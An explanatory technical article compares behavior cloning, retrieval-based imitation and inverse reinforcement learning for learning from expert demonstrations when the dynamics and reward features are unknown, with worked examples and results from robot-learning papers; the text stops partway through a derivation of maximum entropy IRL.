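# Imitation Learning or Inverse Reinforcement Learning When the Dynamics and Features Are Unknown

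## Learning from an expert when neither the dynamics nor the features are given

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recordings of someone or something that already has it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to program, or when nobody can write down a satisfactory way to score it. Driving is a standard example because most adults can drive but few could state the rules they follow, and a hand-written score for good driving would almost certainly omit something important.

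A program can learn from recordings of an expert in two ways. Behavior cloning copies what the expert did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what the expert was trying to achieve, usually so that the program can plan toward the same goal. Choosing between them is hardest when both the dynamics (how actions change the world) and the features (the properties of a situation that matter) are unknown. Early IRL methods took both as inputs, while behavior cloning appears to require neither.

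### The decision problem

Both approaches usually describe the expert's task as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states $S$, where a state describes the situation so fully that knowing the past as well would not improve a prediction of the future;
- a set of actions $A$;
- the transition dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$;
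- a reward function $r(s, a)$, a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards;
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps in the task, which can be infinite if the discount keeps the total reward finite.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a starting state is the expected total of discounted rewards:

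$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The expectation is over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the policy and the dynamics produce together. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. If $r$ and $p$ are known and there are not too many states, dynamic programming can find an optimal policy by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Reinforcement learning approximates an optimal policy by trial and error, and can do so without an explicit $p$.

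The dynamics are usually the largest of these objects. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers in a policy and $|S|^2|A|$ in the dynamics. For a town with 100 intersections and four directions at each, the policy has 300 and the dynamics have 40,000. Most of the 40,000 are zero in any real road network, but a learner without a map has to find out which ones.

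Expert demonstrations are recorded trajectories of states and actions, without rewards, from someone who does the task well. They may not meet the definition above, because the recorded "state" can leave out something the expert saw. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot perceive. The robot learns to make the same detour even where there is no obstacle.

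### Copying the action or inferring the reward

Behavior cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and actions as labels. The designer picks a family of policies $\pi_\theta$, such as neural networks with adjustable weights $\theta$, and training searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable by minimizing $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. Non-parametric imitation stores the demonstrations instead of fitting weights to them. It looks up the examples most like the present state and predicts from their actions. Neither version uses a reward or a model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that cloning also does not have to assume that the expert acted optimally.

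IRL assumes that the expert was maximizing some reward, exactly or approximately, and searches for that reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the usual procedure as a loop that adjusts the reward to explain the demonstrations better, recomputes the best policy under it, and repeats until the results settle. The demonstrations never determine a unique reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behavior. Each IRL method therefore adds a rule for choosing; maximum entropy IRL, for instance, selects the explanation that adds the least assumption beyond the data. Gammelli and colleagues contrast cloning with IRL using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert did, while IRL might teach it to prefer roads with higher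 speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is also useful at intersections the expert never reached.

### Early history

Researchers used cloning before it had that name. Osa and colleagues list work by Widrow and Smith from 1964 and by Chambers and Michie from 1969, and cite Bain and Sammut (1996) for the term. The best-known early system is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van.

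The first version of ALVINN, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN*, was a less direct case of copying an expert than its reputation suggests, because no human drove during training. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labeled with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead. It then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

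Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) introduced learning from a human driver, and about five minutes of watching a person steer was enough to train the network. This raised a new difficulty, because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it. Small mistakes can then carry the network into scenes it has no examples for, a problem called compounding error. To address this, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra images, and corrected the steering direction for each one. That correction depends on knowing how steering moves a van, so he supplied a little of the dynamics by hand.

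The inverse problem has roots in control theory and economics. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which quadratic costs would make a given control rule optimal for a linear system. In 1987 John Rust, the second author of that survey, extended economists' models of single choices to sequences of choices. An optimal policy generally picks one action in each state, but people in the same recorded state choose differently. To account for this, Rust's model adds a random term to the reward of each action, and the decision maker sees this term but the analyst does not.

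Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Russell treated it more fully in 2000. They wanted to use it to model how people and animals learn, and to find a reward for building a capable artificial agent. Economists were studying much the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that Rust's model and maximum entropy IRL coincide when their random terms have matching scales. The same reward then predicts the same behavior under both, so no amount of recorded behavior can distinguish them.

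### Four levels of information

Much of the disagreement about what each approach "needs" comes from people having different data in mind. It helps to separate four cases.

The least data a learner can have is an unordered collection of expert state-action pairs. These show what the expert does in each recorded state, but not what happens next.

Expert trajectories keep states and actions in order, so each step from $s_t$ and $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is also a sample of the dynamics. Kang treats triples $(s, a, s')$ from a single expert, with no rewards, as the standard setting for IRL from recorded data. These triples only show the consequences of actions the expert took. For example, a careful driver's log doesn't show what happens after running a red light.

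Logged transitions from other behavior, such as that of novices, an older controller or a machine acting at random, can fill some of those gaps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical case as data from an unknown policy, or a mixture of policies, with no chance to collect more. These records are evidence about the dynamics, but a learner that copied all of them would copy bad driving along with good.

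In the richest case, the learner either can act in the real or a simulated environment during training or is given $p$ itself. An explicit $p$ allows exact calculation, while a simulator returns one sampled next state at a time. Both kinds of access let the learner investigate actions that the expert never took.

The table shows what the main families of method require.

| Family | Expert state-action pairs | Expert trajectories | Other logged transitions | Interaction or known model |
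|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, including non-parametric imitation | Enough | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Interactive cloning (the expert labels states the learner reaches) | Enough to start | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Interaction, plus an expert on call |
| Classical IRL | Too little | The usual input | Can help to estimate a model | A known or estimated model |
| Adversarial methods (a classifier compares learner with expert) | Enough for some, as the expert's share of the data | Necessary if the classifier scores transitions | No role in the standard form | Interaction |
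| IRL from logged transitions | Too little | Enough, with further assumptions about the reward | Can widen coverage | Unnecessary |
| Offline imitation from mixed logs | Enough for some methods | Necessary for others | Necessary | Unnecessary |

Several statements about what IRL requires look contradictory because each is accurate for only part of the field. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of classical IRL. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead requires online interaction for the reinforcement learning step after IRL has found a reward. Kang requires neither. *TROFI* (2025) restricts the adversarial methods to online use, then lists three methods that learn offline from logs without rewards.

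The terms "model-free" and "model-based" are also confusing because the two fields use them differently. In reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust explain, a method is "model-free" if it uses raw transitions without estimating $p$. Econometricians often call methods that use historical data "model-based", because one could estimate $p$ from the data. A method that learns from a log of trips without estimating $p$ can therefore be given either label.

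### Two meanings of "features"

In IRL, features are usually the terms of the reward function. The designer supplies measurements $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$, such as the length or the roughness of a road, and assumes

$$r(s, a) = w_1 \phi_1(s, a) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(s, a).$$

The algorithm then only has to find the weights. If the list omits something the expert cared about, and nothing on the list is a proxy for it, no choice of weights can account for it.

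"Features" can also mean the representation in which a program describes and compares states. Osa and colleagues define a trajectory as a sequence of features and allow the features to be raw pixels. Pixels can work as input to a policy, but they make poor reward terms because a weighted sum of brightness values cannot express "keep a safe distance from the car ahead". The representation also includes the basis functions with which a program approximates a value function, which Rawat and Rust in one place also call features.

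Non-parametric imitation has no reward, so it needs no reward terms. It still needs a representation, because someone must choose how to measure the similarity between stored examples and the present state. Even the choice of units can change the program's decision. Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h, 10 meters behind another. In one stored example, the expert held a speed of 52 km/h with a gap of 40 meters. In another, the expert braked at 58 km/h with a gap of 11 meters. With gaps in meters, the straight-line distances from the present state to these examples are about 30 and 8, so the program copies the second and brakes. With gaps in kilometers, the distances are about 2 and 8, so it copies the first and holds its speed.

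A neural network trained by cloning can learn part of its representation. When Pomerleau trained ALVINN on roads of a single width, its internal units learned to respond to whole roads in particular positions. When the training roads varied in width, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road instead. Pomerleau concluded that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". That is mostly right, although the programmer still chose a 30-by-32-pixel image and, for the camera, only the blue band, which gave the best contrast between the road and its surroundings.

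When the features are unknown, IRL lacks a list of what the expert might value, while cloning lacks a definition of which situations count as similar. The missing definition is a bigger problem for cloning methods that store examples than for those that train a network.

### A two-route example

A small example helps keep these distinctions clear. At a junction S, a traveler chooses between two routes to the same destination. A log records what each of ten past travelers did.

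| Route from S | Length | Roughness | Travelers who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Smooth | 3 | 0 | 8 |

This can be modeled as a decision process with one decision state (S), two actions (smooth and rough) and a horizon of one step. Length and roughness are candidate reward features. The state-action pairs are eight copies of (S, smooth) and two of (S, rough).

To clone the travelers, let $q$ be the probability that the policy takes the smooth route. The log-likelihood of the travelers' eight smooth choices and two rough ones is $8 \log q + 2 \log(1 - q)$. It is largest where $8/q = 2/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.8$. Non-parametric imitation gives the same probability if it retrieves all ten examples and copies their proportions. If it copies the majority instead, it takes the smooth route every time.

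With only ten travelers, an exact 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, and more travelers would narrow it. The calculation did not use the length or roughness of either route, or where the two roads lead.

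## The case for copying from state-action pairs alone

The best argument for behavior cloning when the dynamics and features are both unknown is that anyone who wants to copy the ten travelers at the junction can start as soon as they have the log. If the goal is only to act as the expert did, the reward and the dynamics are intermediate steps, and a learner that has to estimate them can get either one wrong.

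Cloning is also convenient. Designers can train a policy with standard supervised learning software and check its predictions on demonstrations they held back. Training involves no planning, and a robot can use the resulting policy at once.

### The cloning objective

Averaged over $N$ recorded pairs, the cloning loss from the introduction is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

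When the actions are a short list of options, such as two routes, this is the usual loss for training a classifier. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common choice is a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$, centered on the network's prediction $f_\theta(s)$. Each term of the loss is then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) = \frac{(a_i - f_\theta(s_i))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

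so minimizing $L$ is the same as least-squares regression. With enough data, a flexible network trained this way approaches the average of the expert's actions in each state.

This loss does not include the next state, so cloning does not need the dynamics. It also does not include the unfamiliar states that the trained policy can reach as its errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use, known as covariate shift, one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. It also means that a low prediction error does not guarantee success, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, Wang (2026) trained sets of robot-arm networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their errors on held-out demonstrations were within about 0.01 degrees of each other, but their success rates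 differed by as much as 15 to 20 percentage points.

### Predicting from stored examples

Non-parametric imitation needs even less machinery, because it replaces the training of a policy with a search. The version that Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, used for robots with cameras has four steps:

1. Encode the present state $s$ as a list of numbers $e(s)$. These can be direct measurements, or a neural network can compute them from an image.
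2. Calculate the distance $d_i = \lVert e(s) - e(s_i) \rVert$ to every stored state and keep the $k$ nearest.
3. Give each of these neighbors a weight that falls with distance, $w_i = e^{-d_i} / \sum_j e^{-d_j}$.
4. Output the weighted average of their actions, $\hat{a} = \sum_i w_i a_i$.

Researchers in this field call the procedure locally weighted regression. With $k = 1$ it copies the action of the single nearest example.

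Suppose a car is 0.3 meters to the right of the middle of its lane. The program has two stored examples. At 0.4 meters to the right, the expert steered 10 degrees to the left, and in the middle of the lane the expert steered 0 degrees. The distances are 0.1 and 0.3, so the program steers

$$\hat{a} = \frac{e^{-0.1}\times 10 + e^{-0.3}\times 0}{e^{-0.1}+e^{-0.3}} = \frac{0.905 \times 10}{0.905+0.741} \approx 5.5 \text{ degrees}$$

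to the left. If the expert's unstated rule was 25 degrees for every meter off center, the right answer was 7.5 degrees. The program steers too little because the weights hardly distinguish between distances this small, and the farther example still gets 45% of the say.

Keeping the examples lets an engineer trace an action back to the recordings behind it. It also makes a bad demonstration easier to remove. Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, point out that a program that looks up its answers stops using a demonstration as soon as someone deletes it, while a trained network has to be retrained first. However, storage and search time grow with the number of examples.

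### The choice of distance

A change of units can change which stored example is nearest, as in the earlier car-following example. With weighted averages, units matter even when the order of the neighbors stays the same. The lane calculation used meters, but in centimeters the distances are 10 and 30, the nearer example gets practically all the weight, and the program steers 10 degrees.

Real robots show the same sensitivity. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Grasping with Chopsticks*, built a robot that picks up small cubes and balls with chopsticks, and recorded 500 successful demonstrations for each of three objects. When they measured positions from the object instead of from the robot's base, the success rate of their nearest-neighbor program rose from 33% to 53% over 75 trials. A cloned neural network improved less, from 37% to 44%. Even with a carefully tuned distance, the nearest-neighbor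 program moved jerkily and sometimes stopped above the object, because the human expert had often paused there.

In one respect, choosing a distance is easier than choosing reward features for IRL, because the recorded actions are direct evidence about which differences matter. If the expert acts similarly in two states, the differences between them probably matter little. For a simulated task in which one robot arm hands a cube to another, Wang trained the encoder to give similar codes to moments after which the expert made similar movements. In early tests, averaging the stored actions succeeded 70% of the time with this encoder, but never with one trained only on how the images looked. Adang and colleagues use linear regression to predict the expert's next actions from each recorded history, and treat two histories as close if the predictions are close.

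### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

A better distance measure does not help if the expert has two good ways of doing something. Suppose the expert sometimes passes a parked car on the left and sometimes on the right. If two equally close examples steer 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right, averaging them sends the car straight into the parked one. Networks trained by least squares have the same problem because they also learn the average action. Pari and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an average of valid actions is itself valid.

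Some actions do not average well even when the expert is consistent. A turn of 170 degrees to the left and one of 170 degrees to the right leave an object in nearly the same orientation, but their average is no turn. One of the baseline retrieval programs in *RE4* (2026) therefore averages only positions and takes the rotation and gripper command from the nearest example.

Copying the nearest example avoids blending different actions, but the nearest example can change from one moment to the next, so a car might start to pass on the left and then swerve right. A cloned policy that outputs a probability distribution with two peaks can represent both options and choose one. Parametric cloning therefore has the advantage here, provided that the designer does not use least squares.

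### Early robot results with few demonstrations

Schaal and Atkeson applied nearest-neighbor control to robot juggling in 1994. In 2021 and 2022, three projects at New York University showed that it could work well on real robots with very few demonstrations.

For the first, Pari and colleagues' VINN, three people recorded 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors in their kitchens, using a hand-held grabber with a camera on it. The encoder was pretrained on ordinary photographs, then adapted to the recordings without using the actions. The other two projects used a four-fingered robot hand. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (DIME; Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues, 2022), a person controlled the hand by moving their own in front of a camera. *Holo-Dex* (Arunachalam and Güzey, 2022) replaced the camera with a virtual reality headset.

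| Project | Task | Demonstrations | Nearest neighbors | Best cloned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINN | Open a cabinet door | 71 | 80% | 53% |
| DIME | Flip an object | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| DIME | Spin a knob | 30 | 60% | 0% |
| DIME | Rotate a cube by 90 degrees | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Holo-Dex | Rotate an object in the palm | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Holo-Dex | Flip an object | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Holo-Dex | Spin a can | 30 | 100% | 0% |
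| Holo-Dex | Open a bottle | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Holo-Dex | Slide and lift a card | 30 | 30% | 0% |
| Holo-Dex | Slide and lift a pad of sticky notes | 30 | 30% | 0% |

The VINN figures come from 30 trials and the others from ten each. The DIME figures are for a version that received the positions of the fingertips and the object. A version that used images did slightly better at flipping (90%) but never spun the knob. Arunachalam and colleagues attribute that failure to a poor encoding of a cluttered scene. VINN also depended on its encoder. With one trained only on ordinary photographs, the robot sometimes grasped the handle but never opened the door.

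Ke and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why looking up old actions would do better than a trained network. An average of stored actions always lies within the range of what the expert did, while a network's output in an unfamiliar state can be almost anything. If the actions are target positions for the robot, copying one also pulls the robot back toward places the expert visited. Ke and colleagues note that this would not hold for a robot controlled by motor torques.

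These results are less decisive than the column of zeros makes them look, because a cloned network that never succeeds at any of nine hand tasks may just be a weak network, and all three projects share an author. With the full pushing and stacking datasets, of roughly 750 to 930 demonstrations, Pari and colleagues found that a network trained end to end predicted the expert's actions about as well as VINN or better. Newer networks also work better with little data. On Wang's cube task, with 40 human demonstrations, a diffusion policy (a network that generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one) succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 47% for averaging the stored actions with settings chosen from the recordings alone.

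### DARP: correcting each neighbor's action

In the lane example, the stored actions were correct for the states in which the expert took them. The mistake was to use them unchanged somewhere else. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, train a network to make the adjustment. Their method, DARP, finds the $k$ nearest stored states and gives the network three things for each: the neighbor's state $s_i$, the expert's action there $a_i$, and the difference vector $s_i - s$ between that state and the present one. The network proposes an action from each neighbor, and the program averages the proposals:

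$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_\theta(s_i,\; a_i,\; s_i - s)$$

Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{a}$ and the expert's action, as in plain cloning. In the lane example, a network that had learned the 25-degrees-per-meter rule would predict $10 - 25 \times 0.1 = 7.5$ degrees from the first neighbor and $0 + 25 \times 0.3 = 7.5$ degrees from the second. Both predictions are correct, so their average is also correct.

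#### The smoothing argument

Pfeifer and colleagues explain the advantage as a form of smoothing. The loss in plain cloning only checks the recorded states, so a network can fit all of them and still swing wildly in between. One remedy is to add a penalty for predicting very different actions in neighboring states:

$$\sum_j \Big[ \lVert f(s_j) - a_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{neighbors of } j} w_i \lVert f(s_j) - f(s_i) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

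Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue that if the expert's actions change smoothly with the state, the penalty makes the fitted policy less sensitive to which demonstrations were sampled and limits how sharply it can change between neighboring states.

Averaging over neighbors has a similar effect to the penalty, with no penalty weight to tune. Any pattern of actions across the stored states is a sum of components, each with a number $\mu$ between 0 and 2 that is larger for more jagged components. The penalty multiplies a component by $1/(1+\lambda\mu)$, while averaging multiplies it by $1-\mu$. With $\lambda = 1$, these factors nearly agree for smooth components. At $\mu = 0.1$, for example, they are 0.91 and 0.90.

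The equivalence is looser than Pfeifer and colleagues suggest. When $\mu$ is above 1, the averaging factor is negative, and at $\mu = 2$ it is $-1$, which reverses the most jagged component without shrinking it. The factor also applies to the network's proposals before averaging, and training could compensate by making those proposals more jagged. The proof also covers a simpler network, whose input includes each neighbor's state but not the difference vector.

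#### The experiments

The first set of tests used simulated walking and running machines, with demonstrations from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores over 100 trials; higher is better.

| Method | Hopper (one leg) | Ant (four legs) | Walker (two legs) | HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest neighbor | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
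| Locally weighted regression | 1704 | 847 | 1485 | 1946 |
| Plain cloning | 2314 | 2376 | 2658 | 1063 |
| Cloning with the smoothing penalty | 2794 | 3869 | 4371 | 702 |
| DARP | 3546 | 4383 | 4894 | 5515 |

Plain cloning easily beats both purely non-parametric methods on the first three machines. On HalfCheetah, however, locally weighted regression beats plain cloning by almost 900 points. The 95% margins are wide (±567 and ±371), but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So a trained network is not always better than a weighted average, though both are far from the best score on this task.

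The HalfCheetah results also cast doubt on smoothing as the whole explanation. The explicit penalty helped on the other three machines but lowered the score on HalfCheetah, where DARP scored more than five times as high as plain cloning. When Pfeifer and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DARP on a cube-stacking task, the difference vectors proved crucial, and using random neighbors instead of near ones worked poorly. Leaving out the neighbors' actions did less damage, which is surprising for a retrieval-based method and suggests that the stored examples serve mainly as reference points for describing the present state.

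A further test supports this reading. In six runs where plain cloning failed and DARP succeeded, Pfeifer and colleagues examined the state at which the two began to diverge. It was rarer than 99% of the training states, but the differences between it and its neighbors were within the normal range, so DARP had been trained on similar inputs.

DARP also outperformed plain cloning on robot arms. On six simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer and threading a needle through a ring, plain cloning succeeded in 28% to 54% of trials and DARP in 43% to 85%, an improvement of 15 to 31 points per task. On three tasks using camera images, the improvements were 31 to 38 points. On a real robot that had to screw a leg into a small table, success rose from 44% to 92%, with 50 trials per policy. Both real-robot policies were diffusion policies, so DARP improved on a strong kind of network there. With human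 demonstrations of cube stacking, the gain was smaller, from 45% to 60%.

DARP also handled two cases where averaging works poorly. In a maze where nearby positions on either side of a wall call for opposite movements, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for plain cloning. In a task with several good ways to push a block, Pfeifer and colleagues replaced the simple average with a network that outputs a distribution with several peaks, and the score rose from 48 to 70.

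Two details weaken the claim that DARP needs only what plain cloning needs. First, its distance usually compares the last several states as well as the present one, which requires recordings in order. Second, someone has to choose how much history and how many neighbors to use. With little or no history, DARP did worse than plain cloning on cube stacking. It also did worse with too few neighbors, and worked best with about 500. When Pfeifer and colleagues chose these settings from prediction error alone, DARP still beat plain cloning on stacking, with a success rate of 31% to 12%.

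Wang reran DARP's published code on three of the image-based tasks and got success rates of 35%, 43% and 51%, well below the original 52%, 75% and 76%. Plain cloning also dropped, to between 10% and 20%. DARP led by 24 to 31 points, somewhat less than in the original paper but still a large margin. Its lead over cloning looks more reliable than its absolute scores.

### Other hybrids from 2026

Adang and colleagues' method, Behavior Predictive Control, picks the weights that best rebuild the recent history from stored histories, and it allows negative weights. In the lane example, the present offset of 0.3 meters is $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0$, and applying the same weights to the actions gives exactly 7.5 degrees. If the car were 0.5 meters off center, the weights would be 1.25 and −0.25 and the steering angle would be 12.5 degrees, whereas an ordinary average of the two examples could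 never exceed 10. The method then adds a small correction to the action, which it also fits to the demonstrations.

Fitting the retrieval method takes 30 to 120 seconds for the tasks on a real robot arm. Adang and colleagues compared it on these tasks with π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy that they trained further on the same demonstrations for 20 hours. Out of 40 trials each, the retrieval method succeeded 36 times and π0.5 39 times at placing a bag of coffee beans, and 38 and 40 times at putting a sponge in a drawer. On a third task, moving a bag from whichever plate it was on to the other one, the retrieval method succeeded 34 times and π0.5 8 times. This last difference is due more to memory than to retrieval, because π0.5 used only the present observation, and a single image does not show where the bag came from once it is in the air.

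Wang starts from a weighted average of all the stored demonstrations and trains a network to correct it. Surprisingly, a policy that performs worse by itself can be a better starting point for correction. In one comparison on the cube task, copying the nearest example succeeded 61% of the time and a very broad average only 15%. After a correction was trained for each, the nearest-example version succeeded 43% of the time and the broad average 84%. The average is steadier, because the nearest example carries over the quirks of one demonstration and can change abruptly. The average's advantage shrank to 7 points in a later test that gave the nearest-example version extra tuning, and it mostly disappeared when demonstrations were plentiful or computer-generated.

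The complete system reached 76% on the cube task after five minutes of training, close to the diffusion policy's 79% after almost seven hours. It was less reliable on a stricter test that required the second arm to keep hold of the cube. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered, because copying can distinguish good actions from bad ones only by how often they occur. On another task, 90 recordings from the two most skilled operators gave 63% success, while 270 from operators of mixed skill gave 52%.

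Retrieval can also help before training, without the finished policy having to look anything up. *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2025) describes methods that search a large collection of older recordings for moments resembling the new task and add them to the training data for ordinary behavioral cloning.

### How far memory alone can go

The case for purely non-parametric imitation is now fairly narrow, but the case for hybrids is strong. Looking up and averaging actions was a good choice when the alternative was a basic network trained on 30 demonstrations, and it is still quick to set up and easy to inspect. But the trained parts account for most of the recent systems' performance. When Adang and colleagues removed the correction from their method, average success over eight simulated tasks fell from 73% to 42%, and success on cube stacking fell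 from 95% to 6%. Replacing the fitted weights with a simple average lowered success by 10 points. None of these trained parts uses a reward or a dynamics model, so the hybrids strengthen the case for copying, though they weaken the case for doing it without training.

Retrieval alone works well when the test closely repeats the demonstrations. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, Wang's averaged recall succeeded 92.1% of the time without correction and 92.2% with it. Replaying the nearest demonstration from start to finish, without looking at the scene again, worked in 70% of trials. Moving every object by 6 centimeters cut the corrected system's success rate to 54%. A pretrained network that Wang tested on the same scenes fell from 79% to 36%, so retrieval is not the only method with this weakness.

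## The case for learning the expert's reward

When Wang moved every object in the household tasks by 6 centimeters, the right movements changed but the goal stayed the same. The case for IRL is that a program that has learned the goal can plan new movements for the new positions, even if no demonstration resembles them.

### Why the reward might be the better thing to learn

In the best-known version of the argument, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the reward, rather than the policy, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If they are right, a learner should need fewer demonstrations to find a reward than a policy, and should be able to keep using the same reward when the environment changes.

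In a test problem from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the reward takes far fewer numbers to describe than a policy does. An agent moves around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy has to give an action for each of 16,384 cells. The reward is only 64 numbers, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and about nine in ten of those are zero.

One argument for learning the reward is that it transfers better than a policy, which mixes the expert's goals with the conditions the expert worked under. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in how reliably actions work can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays valid. If the new environment has extra states, the designer may only have to extend the reward to cover them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) still motivate IRL this way in *Inferring Transferable Rewards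 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they qualify the claim by writing that a reward transfers "in principle".

Abbeel and Ng rightly call the claim a presupposition of reinforcement learning, since nobody has proved it and it has exceptions. One exception is the lane-keeping rule from the previous section, a policy with a single number, 25 degrees of steering for every meter off center. To get the same behavior from a reward, a designer would need a penalty for being off center, another for sharp steering, and a model of the car.

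The dynamics model is the larger problem. A reward doesn't select any action until a planner combines it with the dynamics. In the town with 100 intersections, the reward might have two weights, but the dynamics have 40,000 numbers. So a program can need much more information to carry out a task than it takes to describe the task.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. They assume the weighted-sum reward from the introduction, or $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$ for short. For any policy $\pi$, they define the feature expectations

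$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \phi(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

A policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$, list the expected discounted total of each feature. For a driver, one entry might be the time spent in the right lane. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of these totals, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

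This means that a learner can do as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wanted. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and the list of weights has length at most 1, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

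Suppose the expert's totals on two features are 6 and 2, and the learner's are 5.9 and 2.1. The distance between these pairs is about 0.14, so the expert's and learner's values differ by at most that much under every allowed choice of weights, including the expert's true ones. The limit on the length of $w$ only sets the scale of the reward, since multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies every difference in value by ten.

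The algorithm searches for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

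When the search stops, the designer can inspect the policies on the list and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. The guarantee covers only the learner's performance, and Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward.

In a simulated highway test, one author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the program imitated all of them recognizably. When demonstrating careful driving, the author spent about 60% of the time in the right lane and 20% in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 60% and 23%. Another style was to hit as many cars as possible. The program gave collisions a positive weight after that demonstration and a negative weight after the careful one.

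The guarantee itself is much more demanding. With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of states does not appear, which supports the succinctness argument. But for the 15 features of the highway test, being 95% sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible total reward would take about 19,000 demonstrations. The program had one per style.

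On the grid, the IRL algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the three copying programs needed. But the comparison favored IRL, which had the exact transition probabilities and a list of features that included every one in the true reward. One copying program moved at random in cells the expert had not visited. The other two used a single set of action probabilities for each block of 256 cells, which was too coarse to represent the expert's policy. So the test shows how much the right model and features help, but not how IRL would compare with a good cloned policy when both are missing.

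### Maximum entropy IRL step by step

Very different behaviors can match the expert's features. If the only features are lane positions, a driver who changes lanes once and a driver who weaves throughout the trip can have the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing, from all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. This distribution adds no preference beyond those that the matching requires.

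If actions have certain results, this distribution has a simple form. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the total of the features along a trajectory $\tau$. Then

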